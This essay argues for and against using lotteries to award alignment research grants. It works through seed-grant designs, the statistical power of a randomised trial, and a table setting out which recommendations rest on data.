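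A grantmaker's skill matters most when a few projects account for most of the value. Suppose six of 60 fundable proposals would lead to something important and the funder can support 30. A lottery would fund three of the six on average. A grantmaker who could rank five of them in the top half would fund two more each round. The stakes are higher still for large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and it would make no sense to decide a grant like that by lottery.

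Experts can also choose bold projects, as programme directors at the US energy agency ARPA-E did. Donors can see whose judgement they are relying on, so they can move their money if that judgement turns out to be poor. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed the fund instead of passing its name to others, partly because they thought its record reflected the particular people who ran it.

### The case for a draw

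All of this depends on whether grantmakers can tell which good proposals will succeed, and nobody has published a test of that in alignment. In the US heart institute's data, reviewers ranked the more successful of two grants higher only about 52% of the time. At that level of skill, the top half of the 60 proposals would contain, on average, barely more than three of the six important ones. Alignment grantmakers may do better because they know more about the applicants, but they also get less feedback, since people in the field can't easily agree on which past grants succeeded.

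The funders value expertise differently. A commenter on the post about grantmakers, who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. If that works, grantmaking may not need such scarce experts, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm. Coefficient Giving replied that its staff sometimes know damaging information that SFF may lack, and that its new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders. This is a good argument for using experts to create organisations, but a weaker one for using them to choose between two similar stipends.

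A lottery would do the least harm in those close decisions. *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives fictionalised examples of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception by AI. If fund managers can't confidently choose between such applications, a tie-break lottery would save them some argument and keep personal connections out of the choice.

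A draw also limits the damage from shared blind spots. When one organisation supplies much of a field's money, a mistaken belief among a few of its staff can close off a whole approach. Random selection from a broad pool could still fund that approach. But several independent funders with different views would provide some of the same protection and keep the benefits of judgement. SFF already tries to do this by giving each recommender influence over part of the budget.

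AI-written applications could push funders towards lotteries or towards more expert judgement. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. It argues for lotteries because scores no longer separate good proposals from well-written ones. But a threshold that nearly every proposal passes is also a poor way to screen entries to a lottery. Funders could equally respond with interviews or small test projects, which require expert judgement.

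I would choose between expert judgement and a lottery by the size and type of grant. Experts should continue to decide large grants and renewals and to search for founders, because private knowledge matters there and mistakes are expensive. There is a reasonable case for using a lottery for first grants of up to about $150,000 to people with little track record.

### Three ways to spend $3 million

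Suppose a funder has $3 million for 30 seed grants of $100,000, a little less than the $3.7 million the Long-Term Future Fund had left when it closed. It receives 200 applications, and 60 pass both a safety screen and a basic quality check. The funder could draw all 30 winners from the pool, use a lottery with bypass, or keep its usual process for half of the money and let applicants choose the other half:

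| | Seed-grant lottery | Lottery with bypass | Applicant review beside the usual process |
|---|---|---|---|
| How proposals win | 30 drawn from 60 | 10 funded outright, 20 drawn from the other 50 | Staff choose 15, applicants choose 15 |
| Chance of winning the draw | 50% | 40% | No draw |
| Novel proposals funded, on average | 5 | 4.6 | Unknown |
| Unfunded group for a randomised comparison | 30 | 30 | None |

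The third row uses the earlier pool, in which ten of the 60 proposals are novel and reviewers rank most of those low. The top 30 by rank would include about four novel proposals, and even the full lottery would fund only about one more. Encouraging more people to propose novel work could easily matter more.

The bypass protects proposals that reviewers consider outstanding, and applicants seem to want this. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* reports that researchers in New Zealand wanted the council to fund outstanding applications outright. A funder could reasonably choose the bypass for that reason alone. To limit the harm to novel research, it could give the outright grants to proposals with one very enthusiastic supporter instead of those with the highest average score.

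Applicant review would require far more work. If 190 proposals passed the safety screen and each received eight reviews, applicants would have to write 1,520 reviews. The German applicants took about an hour and a quarter per review, so this would take roughly 1,900 hours. But the funder would learn which projects a different set of judges prefers and could compare how novel the two lists are. If both groups chose the same project, each could move down its list to fill the spare place.

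This third design suits the Alignment Project, which has a large and scattered pool of applicants. For a small seed fund, I would start with the full lottery because it is simple and gives the clearest comparison.

### What a draw could teach

Because only luck separates the 30 winners from the 30 losers, a draw can show what the grants achieve, which ordinary selection can't.

The funder should choose an outcome in advance, such as whether an applicant has, within a year, produced a result that another research group has used. People who don't know which applicants won the draw should judge it. Applicants would also have to agree before the draw to report back even if they lose, perhaps for a small payment. Otherwise the funder might hear mostly from satisfied winners.

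The number of projects needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without a grant and *p*₂ the rate with one. If a grant raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80. One round with 30 people in each group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise, so the funder would need three rounds, or four with the bypass, which leaves only 20 drawn winners a round.

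Smaller effects and rarer outcomes are much harder to detect:

| Success rate without and with a grant | Projects per group | Rounds of 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 3 |
| 27% and 40% | 190 | 7 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 10 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 38 |

The second row shows what would happen if a third of the losers found equivalent money elsewhere. This is a serious concern in alignment, where funders now share applications. The last row is a bigger problem for exploratory portfolios, because a trial of this size can't measure the rare major successes they are meant to produce. Such a trial could show that small grants help people produce useful early work, but not that they produce breakthroughs.

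Three quarterly rounds, each followed for a year, would take about 18 months. Several funders could finish sooner by running lotteries in parallel with the same screening criteria and outcome measure. Nobody would lose funding for the sake of the experiment, provided the money would have run out anyway.

The funder can learn whether the lottery selects more novel work by asking reviewers to mark privately, before the draw, the 30 proposals they would have funded, and having independent experts score all 60 for novelty. One round could then detect a gap in average novelty of about 0.7 standard deviations between the reviewers' 30 choices and the other 30, even if no draw took place.

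The draw adds a test of the reviewers' judgement. About 15 of the 30 winners would be the reviewers' favourites, and the other 15 would be proposals they would have rejected. If the favourites succeeded 40% of the time and the others 20%, the funder would need about six rounds to detect the difference. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers and SFF's recommenders could both take part, which would begin to answer the commenter's question about how much expertise matters.

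### Which advice rests on data?

Some of this advice has support from experiments or surveys in other fields, but none of it has data from alignment grants behind it.

| Advice for an alignment funder | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Don't expect a draw alone to bring in more novel work | Data, but weak: Austria's evaluation of its seed grants found no reliable sign of this |
| Ask for unproven ideas and keep the first application short | Data from surveys and interviews in Germany and Austria, without a controlled comparison |
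| Have reviewers score before they see other opinions | Data from experiments with medical reviewers, who weren't judging novelty |
| Use applicant review in large calls, with separate pools | Some data that it works in practice; reasoning about rivals and friends |
| Admit a proposal to the pool if one reviewer supports it | Reasoning, with invented approval rates |
| Screen for harm before a draw, and allow a veto | Reasoning |
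| Keep draws to seed grants and leave large grants to experts | Mostly reasoning; the data on how well reviewers predict success come from medical research |
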